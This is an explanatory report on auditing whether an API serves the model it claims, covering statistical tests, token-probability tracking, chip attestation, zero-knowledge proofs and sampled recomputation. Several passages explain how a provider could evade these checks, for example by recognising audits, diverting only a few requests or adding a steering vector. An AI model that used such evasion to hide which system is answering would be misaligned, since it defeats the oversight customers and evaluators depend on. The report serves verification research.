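A text classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to guess which model wrote an answer. It needs only text from the API, but the tester must first collect many answers from each candidate model. Earlier work reported about 98 percent accuracy in telling different models apart, and around 80 percent in telling larger and smaller models from one series apart. Cai and colleagues gave classifiers 10,000 training answers per version and asked them to separate four models from their compressed copies. Across 32 combinations of model, compression and classifier, accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

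Benchmark scores were little better at revealing compression. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8 percent. On a set of hard science questions, the compressed version scored higher, at 33.2 percent compared with 29.6 percent.

Some classifiers rely on questions chosen to bring out differences between models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested one called LLMmap on services they had built, so they knew which model was behind each. It wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. The substitutions replaced a model with another company's model, with a different version, or, if it was a reasoning model, with one that answers without reasoning first, and none involved compression.

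### Comparing two sets of answers

Model equality testing compares a sample of the API's answers with a sample from a reference copy, meaning a trusted copy of the claimed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the gap with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two independent answers from the reference copy, *q* and *q*′ are two from the API, E is the average, and *k* is a score for how similar two answers are. The formula compares the similarity within each sample to the similarity between the two samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

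Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit", and let *k* be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The reference copy outputs "apple" 80 percent of the time and "pear" 20 percent, while the API outputs each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two API answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

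With real samples the estimate is rarely exactly zero, so the tester has to know how large it could get by chance. One method is to mix the two samples and randomly divide them again many times, recomputing the MMD each time. If the reference returned "apple" four times and the API returned "pear" four times, only 2 of the 70 ways to divide the eight answers into equal groups would completely separate the fruits, so the chance of a gap this large under H₀ is 2/70, or about 3 percent.

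Exact matches are rare in longer answers, so Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" match in two positions out of three. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, this version of the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against changes that included compression, extra training and hidden watermarks.

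They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of one provider's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A flag didn't prove that a provider had swapped the model, because the null hypothesis allowed only two levels of numerical precision, so a different precision or an undocumented setting could also have caused the difference. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The authors disclosed this connection and wrote that they had shared nothing with any provider before publication.

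A related method, the rank-based uniformity test (RUT), also needs a reference copy. *DiFR* (2025) explains that for each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the API and typically 100 from the reference copy, then uses the reference copy's token probabilities to rank the API's answer among the reference answers. If the API is honest, its ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. These methods compare distributions, whereas recomputation checks a particular answer but needs the provider's help.

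### Comparing token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to every possible token before choosing one. Some APIs return the few highest probabilities, which contain far more information than the chosen token alone. For example, two models may both answer "Paris", one with a probability of 97 percent and the other with 91 percent.

Even if a provider serves the model it claims to, the API's numbers won't exactly match the reference copy's, because they vary slightly with the chips, the software and even the other requests the server is handling. Identical settings don't produce identical text either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to various services with the models set to always pick the most likely token, and the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies.

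Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, dealt with this noise by averaging. They sent a single letter, "x", asked for one token in reply, and repeated the request. For two samples of replies, their statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average logarithms of token *i*'s probability in each sample, and *n* is the number of different tokens returned. Random reshuffling again shows how large *S* could be by luck. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

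The method needs token probabilities, and Cai and colleagues noted that a provider can block it by withholding them. Only 164 of 710 working endpoints (23 percent) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the companies whose APIs returned none in March 2025. They considered the method the strongest software option, but still not accurate enough.

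### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider might send most requests to the claimed model and only a share, ε, to a cheaper model R. The API's distribution is then Q = (1 − ε)P + εR. Its difference from P is ε(R − P), and because the MMD is a squared distance,

MMD(P, Q) = ε² × MMD(P, R)

In the fruit example, diverting 10 percent of requests would shrink the MMD from 0.18 to 0.0018. Doubling the number of answers roughly halves the noise in the estimate, so catching this diversion takes about 100 times as many answers as catching a complete swap.

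Cai and colleagues saw the effect in simulations with 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 20 percent of the answers came from a compressed version, the power of model equality testing fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20 percent even when every answer came from the compressed version. Gao and colleagues' 77.4 percent is a median over several kinds of change, some easier to detect, so the two results needn't conflict. But they do show that a test's power in one case is a poor guide to its power in another.

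A tester can look for individual answers that the claimed model would hardly ever give, instead of comparing averages. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) does this with a method called IRIS, which asks for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases. When a cheaper model often produces strings that the claimed one almost never does, halving the share of requests diverted to the cheaper model only doubles the number of requests needed to detect it. In one analysis of commercial models, detecting a 40 percent diversion took about 8 requests, and detecting a 5 percent diversion took about 64.

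The version they would use in practice is more cautious and less efficient. With 80 requests, 30 percent of them diverted to another model, it had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. That average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were distinct enough to test. The other 54 included closely related models, which are the substitutes a customer would be least likely to notice.

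### API-TAIL

Honest providers run the same model in different ways, which complicates all these tests. They choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the word choice is), exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition or add default instructions, often without documenting it. A test that treats one setup as the only honest one will raise false alarms about the others. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) proposes testing against a whole set of legitimate setups. Its method relies on the fact that an honest setting tends to shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few that look odd on their own.

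The tester needs the claimed model's weights, but needs only text from the API. The tester sends ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each. The audit has four steps.

1. **Score each answer.** The tester runs the claimed model over the returned text and calculates how surprising each token is. A token's surprisal is *s* = −log(its probability). The model's probabilities also give the surprisal to expect at that point, *H*, and its variance, σ². At temperature *T*, an answer's typicality score is *z*(*T*) = Σ(*s* − *H*) ÷ √(Σσ²), summed over its tokens.
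2. **Adjust the temperature.** The tester tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This absorbs most of a shift that affects the whole batch.
3. **Count the odd answers.** *K* is the number of answers that still score above 3.
4. **Compare the count with a threshold.** The tester generates answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate setups and simulates 2,000 honest audits of each. For each setup, the tester finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5 percent of the time. The largest of these counts is the threshold, and the test flags the API if *K* is higher.

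If an answer has 30 tokens, each with an expected surprisal of 1 and a variance of 1, the expected total is 30 and the standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5. If the actual total is 50, the score is (50 − 30)/√30, or about 3.7, and the answer counts as odd.

If honest scores followed a normal curve, only about one answer in 740 would score above 3, and an audit of 200 answers would usually contain none. The actual thresholds allowed 5 to 8 such answers, because repetition penalties and default instructions still produce some high scores after the temperature adjustment. This allowance limits what the test can catch. If 10 percent of 200 requests go to a substitute model, it produces about 20 answers. With a threshold of 7, the test detects the substitution only if at least eight answers score above 3, so roughly two in five of the substitute's answers must do so.

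Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, based on documentation and a short check of whether the API obeyed the temperature setting. Seventeen served Qwen3.8-27B and nine served Gemma-4-31B-it, both models with downloadable weights. They simulated cheating by mixing real answers from other models into the claimed model's answers. The table gives results for 200 requests, 10 percent of them diverted to a close relative of the claimed model.

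| Claimed model and maximum answer length | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 tokens | 0.035 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, 400 tokens | 0.002 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, 30 tokens | 0.003 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, 400 tokens | 0.069 | 5 | 1.00 |

Mei and colleagues set a limit of 0.10 on the false-alarm rate, and the rate was at most 0.069 at all 26 endpoints. They tested 16 combinations of substitute model, claimed model and answer length. When 10 percent of queries went to the substitute, the probability of detecting it was at least 0.69 in 13 of the combinations, with a median of 0.99 across all 16. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

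The three weak results all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. In one of them, the substitute's answers came from the developer's own platform, with long answers and default settings. The test caught none of the 10 percent diversions there, even with 400 requests, and its power at 25 percent diversion was 0.07. The same substitute from another provider gave the power of 0.69 in the table, so detection can depend on how a provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. A pass with that other provider's substitute would multiply the odds of honesty by about 3 (0.998/0.31). With the substitute from the developer's platform, a pass would be no evidence against a 10 percent diversion.

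Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of model equality testing and RUT on the short answers, allowing for the same set of honest setups. Both had zero power against 10 percent diversion. Model equality testing also missed diversions of up to 25 percent in a separate check with sampling closer to its original design. The older tests may still be useful against complete swaps. Much of their loss of power probably came from using thresholds that had to cover every honest temperature at once, since API-TAIL's power fell to zero in three of the four settings without its temperature adjustment.

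The test's false-alarm rate depends heavily on which honest setups it includes. Leaving out repetition penalties raised the rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint to 0.269 on short answers. An honest provider could likewise be flagged for using a setting that nobody had thought to include. The test also flagged one endpoint, which openly adds its own instructions, in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. Those flags are false alarms if the provider promised only the right weights, but correct if it promised the whole deployed system. By contrast, heavily compressed endpoints mostly passed the test when answers were short.

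### Closed models have no reference copy

Anyone can download Qwen or Gemma and run these tests, but outsiders can't do the same with Claude or GPT-6.

| Test | What the tester needs | Use on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking its name | Text from the API | Possible, but weak |
| Text classifier | Text, and labelled answers from candidate models | Compares a reseller with the developer's API |
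| Model equality testing | Text, and answers from a trusted source | Compares channels or dates |
| RUT | Text, and a reference copy's token probabilities | None |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from both sides | Compares channels or dates, if the API returns them |
| API-TAIL | Text, and the claimed model's weights | None |

For a closed model, the developer is the only source of supposedly genuine answers for comparison. A tester can compare today's answers with last month's, or a reseller's with the developer's. These comparisons test only consistency, so the answers would still match if the developer had served a different model from the one in its system card through every channel since launch.

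A trusted auditor could fill the gap by collecting answers from the evaluated snapshot before launch. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method, in which the auditor prepares a small add-on for each model. The add-on makes the model use a secret set of words more often in the summary of its reasoning, which some services show alongside an answer. The auditor can later check a summary for those words without access to the provider's servers. The method requires the developer's cooperation, and it checks only the summary, so a different model could still have written the answer.

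### Differences between channels

Comparisons between channels have found many discrepancies among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 "shadow APIs", which claim to offer access to official models through undisclosed routes, in 187 research papers. They audited three of these services, testing eight models on each and using the official APIs as the reference. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, LLMmap identified a different model from the one claimed. If every endpoint had served the model it claimed to, the 3 percent false-alarm rate from their own trials would predict about one such mismatch.

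The reason for a mismatch is harder to establish. At two of the 11 endpoints, the answers resembled those of a larger model than the one advertised (GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, for example). A seller trying to save money would have no reason to supply the larger model. Fingerprinting also missed a serious problem. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent there, compared with 84 percent through Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause.

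Users need no reference to test a narrower promise, that a service applies the level of reasoning effort they paid for. Many APIs charge more when a model reasons longer, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a method, SWAP, that compares a service with itself. SWAP sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid level of effort and once at a lower level, then repeats this with new puzzles. If the service treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, and the paid one would win seven times in a row less than 1 percent of the time. The tester continues until the paid answers have won often enough or the budget runs out. This rule limits the chance of certifying a service that ignores the setting to at most 5 percent.

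Six of seven commercial resellers failed an audit for at least one model. Of 89 audits, 69 ended in certification, 9 suggested that the reseller was supplying too little reasoning, and 11 suggested that it was supplying too much on cheap requests, which can raise the bill. Certification shows that the higher setting gives better answers, but not that the reseller supplies all the advertised effort or which model is answering. SWAP also couldn't audit 7 of 27 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, because they solve most puzzles so well at low settings that a cheap test can't find a difference.

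### Changes over time

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used their one-letter test to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were to models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

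Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected one change at xAI's 14 endpoints and none at OpenAI's 19. They observed the OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, so at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year (3/6.9). They also set a high detection threshold to avoid false alarms, so they could have missed smaller changes.

A later method works without token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice. At the minimum temperature, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model returns only one of them. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from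 Together AI, which had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. This confirmation is valuable because most suspected changes can't be checked against anything.

This kind of monitoring can detect that something has changed but not what, because new chips, a repaired fault and a different model can all look alike. With at most 15 requests a day, it can also miss changes that affect few requests, as Anthropic's 2025 routing fault did at first. A one-letter prompt would never have triggered the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5, which applied only to AI research.

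### When the provider recognises the test

All these methods assume that the provider treats a tester's requests like anyone else's. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can defeat an audit it recognises, even if the statistics are sound. Methods that work with ordinary prompts, such as API-TAIL, are harder to recognise because their requests resemble normal use, but an outsider can't confirm that an audit went unnoticed.

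This makes a pass less reliable, but not a flag, because a provider trying to fool the test would want to pass it. A customer who gets a flag should repeat the test with new prompts, rule out different settings as the cause, and then ask the provider to explain.

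## Can a developer prove which model produced an answer?

Outsiders who test a closed model through its API have no trusted copy to compare it with. The developer has one, and could supply evidence that outsiders can check without seeing the weights. To show that an answer came from the model that testers evaluated, the developer has to establish three things:

1. It committed to one set of weights at the time of the evaluation, for example by publishing a hash of the file.
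2. The evaluation ran on those weights.
3. The customer's answer came from those weights.

A developer that doesn't commit to a model's weights in advance can decide afterwards which file counts as the evaluated model. If someone questions an answer, it can produce whichever snapshot fits. If nobody checks which model the evaluation ran on, the developer can commit to a dangerous model, give the testers a safer one, and then truthfully prove that every answer comes from the committed weights, even though the testers never evaluated them. And without evidence of which model produced the answers, the evaluation may be sound while customers use a different model.

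An auditor can check the evaluation by being present when the developer loads the file, computing its hash and running the tests. Nobody can watch every answer a large service produces, so evidence about answers has to come from an automatic method, and there are three main candidates.

| Method | What it involves | Added cost | Whom or what the outsider must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
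| Attestation | A chip signs a statement about the software and model it has loaded | Under 5 percent | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the chip | Pilots with small models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer computes a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave the answer | Typically 1,000 times the original computation or more | The mathematics and its starting parameters | Research prototypes |
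| Recomputation | Someone with the weights reruns a random sample of answers | Depends on the size of the sample | Whoever does the rerun, and the record of answers | Usable now for open models |

On 17 May 2026, two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss these methods. According to FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want such a proof, since it could reveal tampering by an intruder or a disloyal employee.

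### Attestation

A chip that supports attestation leaves the factory with secret numbers burned into it, from which it derives a private key for signing. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an outsider uses this:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control.
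2. The outsider sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and that number, which shows that the report is fresh.
3. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
4. If everything matches, the outsider opens an encrypted connection to that machine, using a key included in the report.

A hash means little to an outsider who doesn't know which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore build almost all of their software from public source code, using a process that gives an identical file to anyone who repeats it. A single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. But developers keep parts of their inference code (the software that runs a model) secret. Trask and colleagues restrict this hidden code to a list of approved functions, none of which can send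 data out of the machine. This keeps the code from leaking an evaluator's questions, but it doesn't show that the code runs the model as the developer described. To establish that, someone the public trusts would have to read the code and vouch for its hash.

Attestation adds little computing overhead. Trask and colleagues put it below 5 percent, and NVIDIA, which sells the chips, advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance.

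This method requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed, so outsiders have to rely on what Intel or AMD says about them. If a chip's secret leaks, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a dishonest developer could sign a report naming the approved model while running another.

Trask and colleagues argue that the guarantee holds unless the manufacturer and the company operating the computers collude. This is reassuring for a customer who rents machines from a cloud company and worries that it will snoop, but less so for one who doubts a developer that runs its own data centre, because that developer has physical access to the chips. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and would need enclosures that prevent or at least record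 tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

Scale is the other obstacle. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. All those chips, and the links between them, would have to be inside the protected system. According to the workshop summary, current implementations are typically unsuitable for practical large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

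Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a system that can use AI chips that don't support attestation themselves. A small trusted program called a loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the chips. A separate server releases the decryption keys only after the loader's machine has proved what software it is running. Anthropic would rely on its computing suppliers for physical security. It designed the system to protect weights and customers' data, not to prove a model's identity to outsiders, and it described the work as early research.

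### Evaluations that keep both sides' secrets

The same hardware can help show which model an evaluation ran on. Developers rarely hand over their weights, because they are expensive to produce and a thief could misuse them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that governments and companies increasingly treat the security of weights as a national security matter. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees them may train on them, deliberately or by accident. An enclave lets the developer load its weights and the evaluator load its questions into a machine that neither can look inside.

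In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using made-up versions of the model and the questions. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave's software proved its identity. The two sides then sent their files over encrypted channels, and the enclave ran the evaluation, delivered the results and shut down.

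The 2024 pilot revealed neither side's secrets, but it didn't use any real ones. The old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's questions. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot hadn't protected real confidential material. The pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but transferring the files, running the evaluation and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer with a secret design would probably refuse to allow.

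*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a second pilot, in which Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave in August. AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the model's responses. Trask and colleagues know of no earlier case in which a developer gave outsiders unencrypted frontier weights to keep the outsiders' benchmark secret, so the enclave allowed a test that developers had otherwise avoided.

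The demonstration was small. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the model was the fastest and cheapest of its family and ran on a single H100 chip. Google also owned the cloud service that hosted the test, so the evaluators had to assume that Google wouldn't attack its own machines or collude with the chip makers to read the questions. That assumption seems safe if the worry is that test questions will end up in training data by accident, but it would be a large assumption for a regulator investigating Google.

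Hiding the weights from evaluators also leaves open whether customers get the same weights that were tested. Proving that they do would require the enclave to publish a hash of the weights it tested, and the servers that answer customers to attest to the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, in which an enclave runs the benchmarks and publishes signed results, and users can then verify that they are dealing with a model that passed. The prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are widely compatible. The paper notes that chips like the H100 would allow larger models, but that support for using several together didn't yet exist.

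The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a chip. The developer expresses the model's calculation as a long series of equations and computes a short proof that the committed weights give the stated answer when applied to the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights.

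Producing the proof is the hard part, because it adds computationally heavy cryptography to every elementary step of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and a model needs roughly one pass for every token it writes. *DiFR* cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of preparatory commitments and 18 days of proving.

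Several 2026 projects reduce the work by proving only part of the calculation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide the model's calculation into chunks, each covering about half of one of its repeated layers. The developer first commits to the numbers that pass between chunks, so it can't change them later. A random draw then selects a few chunks, and the developer proves that each chunk's outputs follow correctly from its inputs. It also always proves the first and last chunks, to tie the calculation to the prompt and the answer.

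| Model | Parameters | Chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 5 of 27 | 28 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 7 of 47 | 4.6 minutes | 1.7 seconds |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | All 47 | 21 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 5 of 163 | 21 minutes | 46 seconds |

Lim and Yong took each measurement once, on different machines, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The 70-billion-parameter result also leaves out most of the work. The proof system needs the model to run in whole-number arithmetic, which took 13.5 hours for a text of at most eight tokens. Preparing the model took another 5.4 hours, though a developer would do that only once per version.

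The probability of catching a cheat depends on how much of the calculation is false. If the developer runs a completely different model, checking almost any chunk will expose it. But if only one of the 161 middle chunks is false, and the draw selects three, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. A developer could create such a fault by adding a steering vector at one point in the model and computing everything after it honestly. Anthropic's system card listed steering vectors among the techniques for limiting Claude Fable 5 without telling users.

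The draw must also come from a source outside the developer's control. If the developer derives it from its own commitments, it can alter them slightly and draw again until the false chunk isn't selected. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

Even a complete proof would apply only to the whole-number version of the model. For TinyLlama, that version and the ordinary one had the same top choice of next token at about 85 percent of positions. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers or else prove something about a model similar to the one it serves. Lim and Yong's prototype also isn't zero-knowledge, so the proofs might reveal information about the weights. The two report these limits plainly, though their company, TrueOpen, plans to use the method commercially.

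Anchuri and colleagues go further in trading certainty for speed. The developer commits to the value of every artificial neuron during the calculation. The checker picks a random neuron in the output layer and tests whether

*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

where *a*ⱼ is the neuron's value, *a*ᵢ are the values feeding into it, *w*ᵢⱼ are the committed weights and φ is a fixed function. The checker then picks one of those inputs, tests it in the same way, and continues back to the prompt. Checking isolated neurons worked poorly, because two models' calculations typically differed noticeably only in the later layers. Following a path takes milliseconds, and it exposed substitute models in tests that included Llama-2-7B. But the guarantee covers only models that behave very differently from the claimed one, so a lightly altered copy might pass. This method reveals some of the model's internal values too.

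Full proofs are getting faster. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports the view that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years, which implies that nobody can produce them yet.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

A simpler approach is to run some of the answers again. The developer records every prompt and answer, a verifier picks some at random, and trusted equipment with the committed weights repeats the calculation. If 1 percent of answers come from another model, and the verifier recognises every mismatch it checks, the chance that 300 random checks all miss is

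(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The number of checks needed depends on how rare the substitution is, not on how many answers the service produces. If one answer in 10,000 comes from another model, 300 checks will miss it 97 percent of the time, and reducing that to 5 percent takes about 30,000 checks. A general sample would probably miss a developer that switches models for only one customer.

The calculation also assumes that the record is complete. A developer could leave the substituted answers out or replace them with genuine ones. To prevent this, the developer could commit to the whole record before the verifier draws the sample, and let customers confirm that their own answers are in it. Researchers at the May workshop discussed how to build such a record securely.

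The main technical problem is that honest reruns often give different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each small addition, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. The order varies with the hardware, the software and the server's load. A tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

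*DiFR*, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (November 2025), deals with this by fixing the deliberate randomness and measuring what remains. A model gives every possible next token a score. Common software then adds random noise to each score and picks the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the noise. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. A verifier with the same seed gets exactly the same noise, so only rounding should separate its totals from the provider's.

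Suppose the model scores "Paris" at 5.0 and "Lyon" at 4.1, the noise is 0.2 and 1.3, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.2 and 5.4, so the answer should be "Lyon". If the provider returned "Paris", the verifier records a gap of 0.2. One small gap could easily come from rounding, but a high average over hundreds of tokens suggests that the provider ran something else. The verifier can compute all the scores in one pass over the finished text, which typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again word by word.

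Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. They used different chips and arrangements of chips to represent honest variation, and more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. They then introduced faults and measured how well the average gap separated faulty batches of tokens from honest ones. The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hardest of the three. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

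| Fault | 300 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Compressed memory of earlier text | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.769 |

The method catches the kind of compression that text classifiers detected barely better than chance. It failed on temperature partly because it allowed for several types of hardware that an honest provider might use. When the verifier used the same setup as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal the temperature fault too. Many answers are shorter than that, so checks for subtle faults have to pool many answers. The calculation with 300 checks, however, assumes that one answer is enough to reveal a switch. If a verifier recognises only half of the substituted answers it checks, 300 checks will miss a 1 percent substitution 22 percent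 of the time.

The second version of the method needs far fewer tokens. While the model runs, the provider records activation fingerprints, which are short summaries of the model's internal values. To make each one, the provider multiplies thousands of these values by a random matrix that the verifier also has, reducing them to a handful of numbers. The verifier computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. For the same Qwen model, two tokens were enough to reach 0.9997 for 4-bit compression.

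However, fingerprints show only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could write an answer with another model, run that answer through the claimed model, and submit genuine fingerprints. This would cost at least as much as running the claimed model alone, so it wouldn't save money, but a developer may accept the expense if it wants customers to see different answers from the claimed model's. The shared seed addresses this because it tests whether the claimed model would have chosen those words. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions where the stakes are high.

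They also audited five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, setting the temperature to zero so they needed no seed. Groq's results were close to those of the uncompressed model. Silicon Flow's results matched the 8-bit compression it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could defeat this audit by serving the right model only at temperature zero.

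Checking an answer requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't do it themselves. An auditor could do it on a secure machine at the developer's site. That machine would have to be large enough to run the model, but because it would handle only the sample, this would require far less trusted equipment than attesting every server. The method also needs adapting for services that speed up a large model by using a smaller one to draft its text, a common technique that Karvonen and colleagues didn't test.

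### Anthropic's prototype

Keri Warr, one of the *DiFR* researchers, works at Anthropic, which promised in April 2026 to produce a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which preserves the text of the promise, defines this as a reliable way to sign a model's outputs so that each signature ties the output to one particular set of weights. Anthropic feared that very sophisticated attackers might one day break in and modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to use the models for their own purposes.

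On 19 October Anthropic declared the goal met and removed it from its list. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the prototype runs on the company's live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic has also begun signing all tokens passed between its internal systems, which has caught one rare and harmless fault. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks that several methods could give high assurance and that "provable inference" suggests too narrow an approach.

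The prototype is good evidence that a developer can run such checks on a commercial service. So far it only helps Anthropic check its own servers, so customers still have to trust the company. Anthropic's update gave no error rates and announced no way for outsiders to use the check. To convince them, Anthropic would have to let someone else both choose which answers to test and either hold the reference weights or verify the signatures. The internal version could still keep a careless company from making false claims. For example, rerunning the answers should reveal a fault like the one in 2025 that sometimes discarded Claude's most likely next word.

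### Filters, instructions and routing

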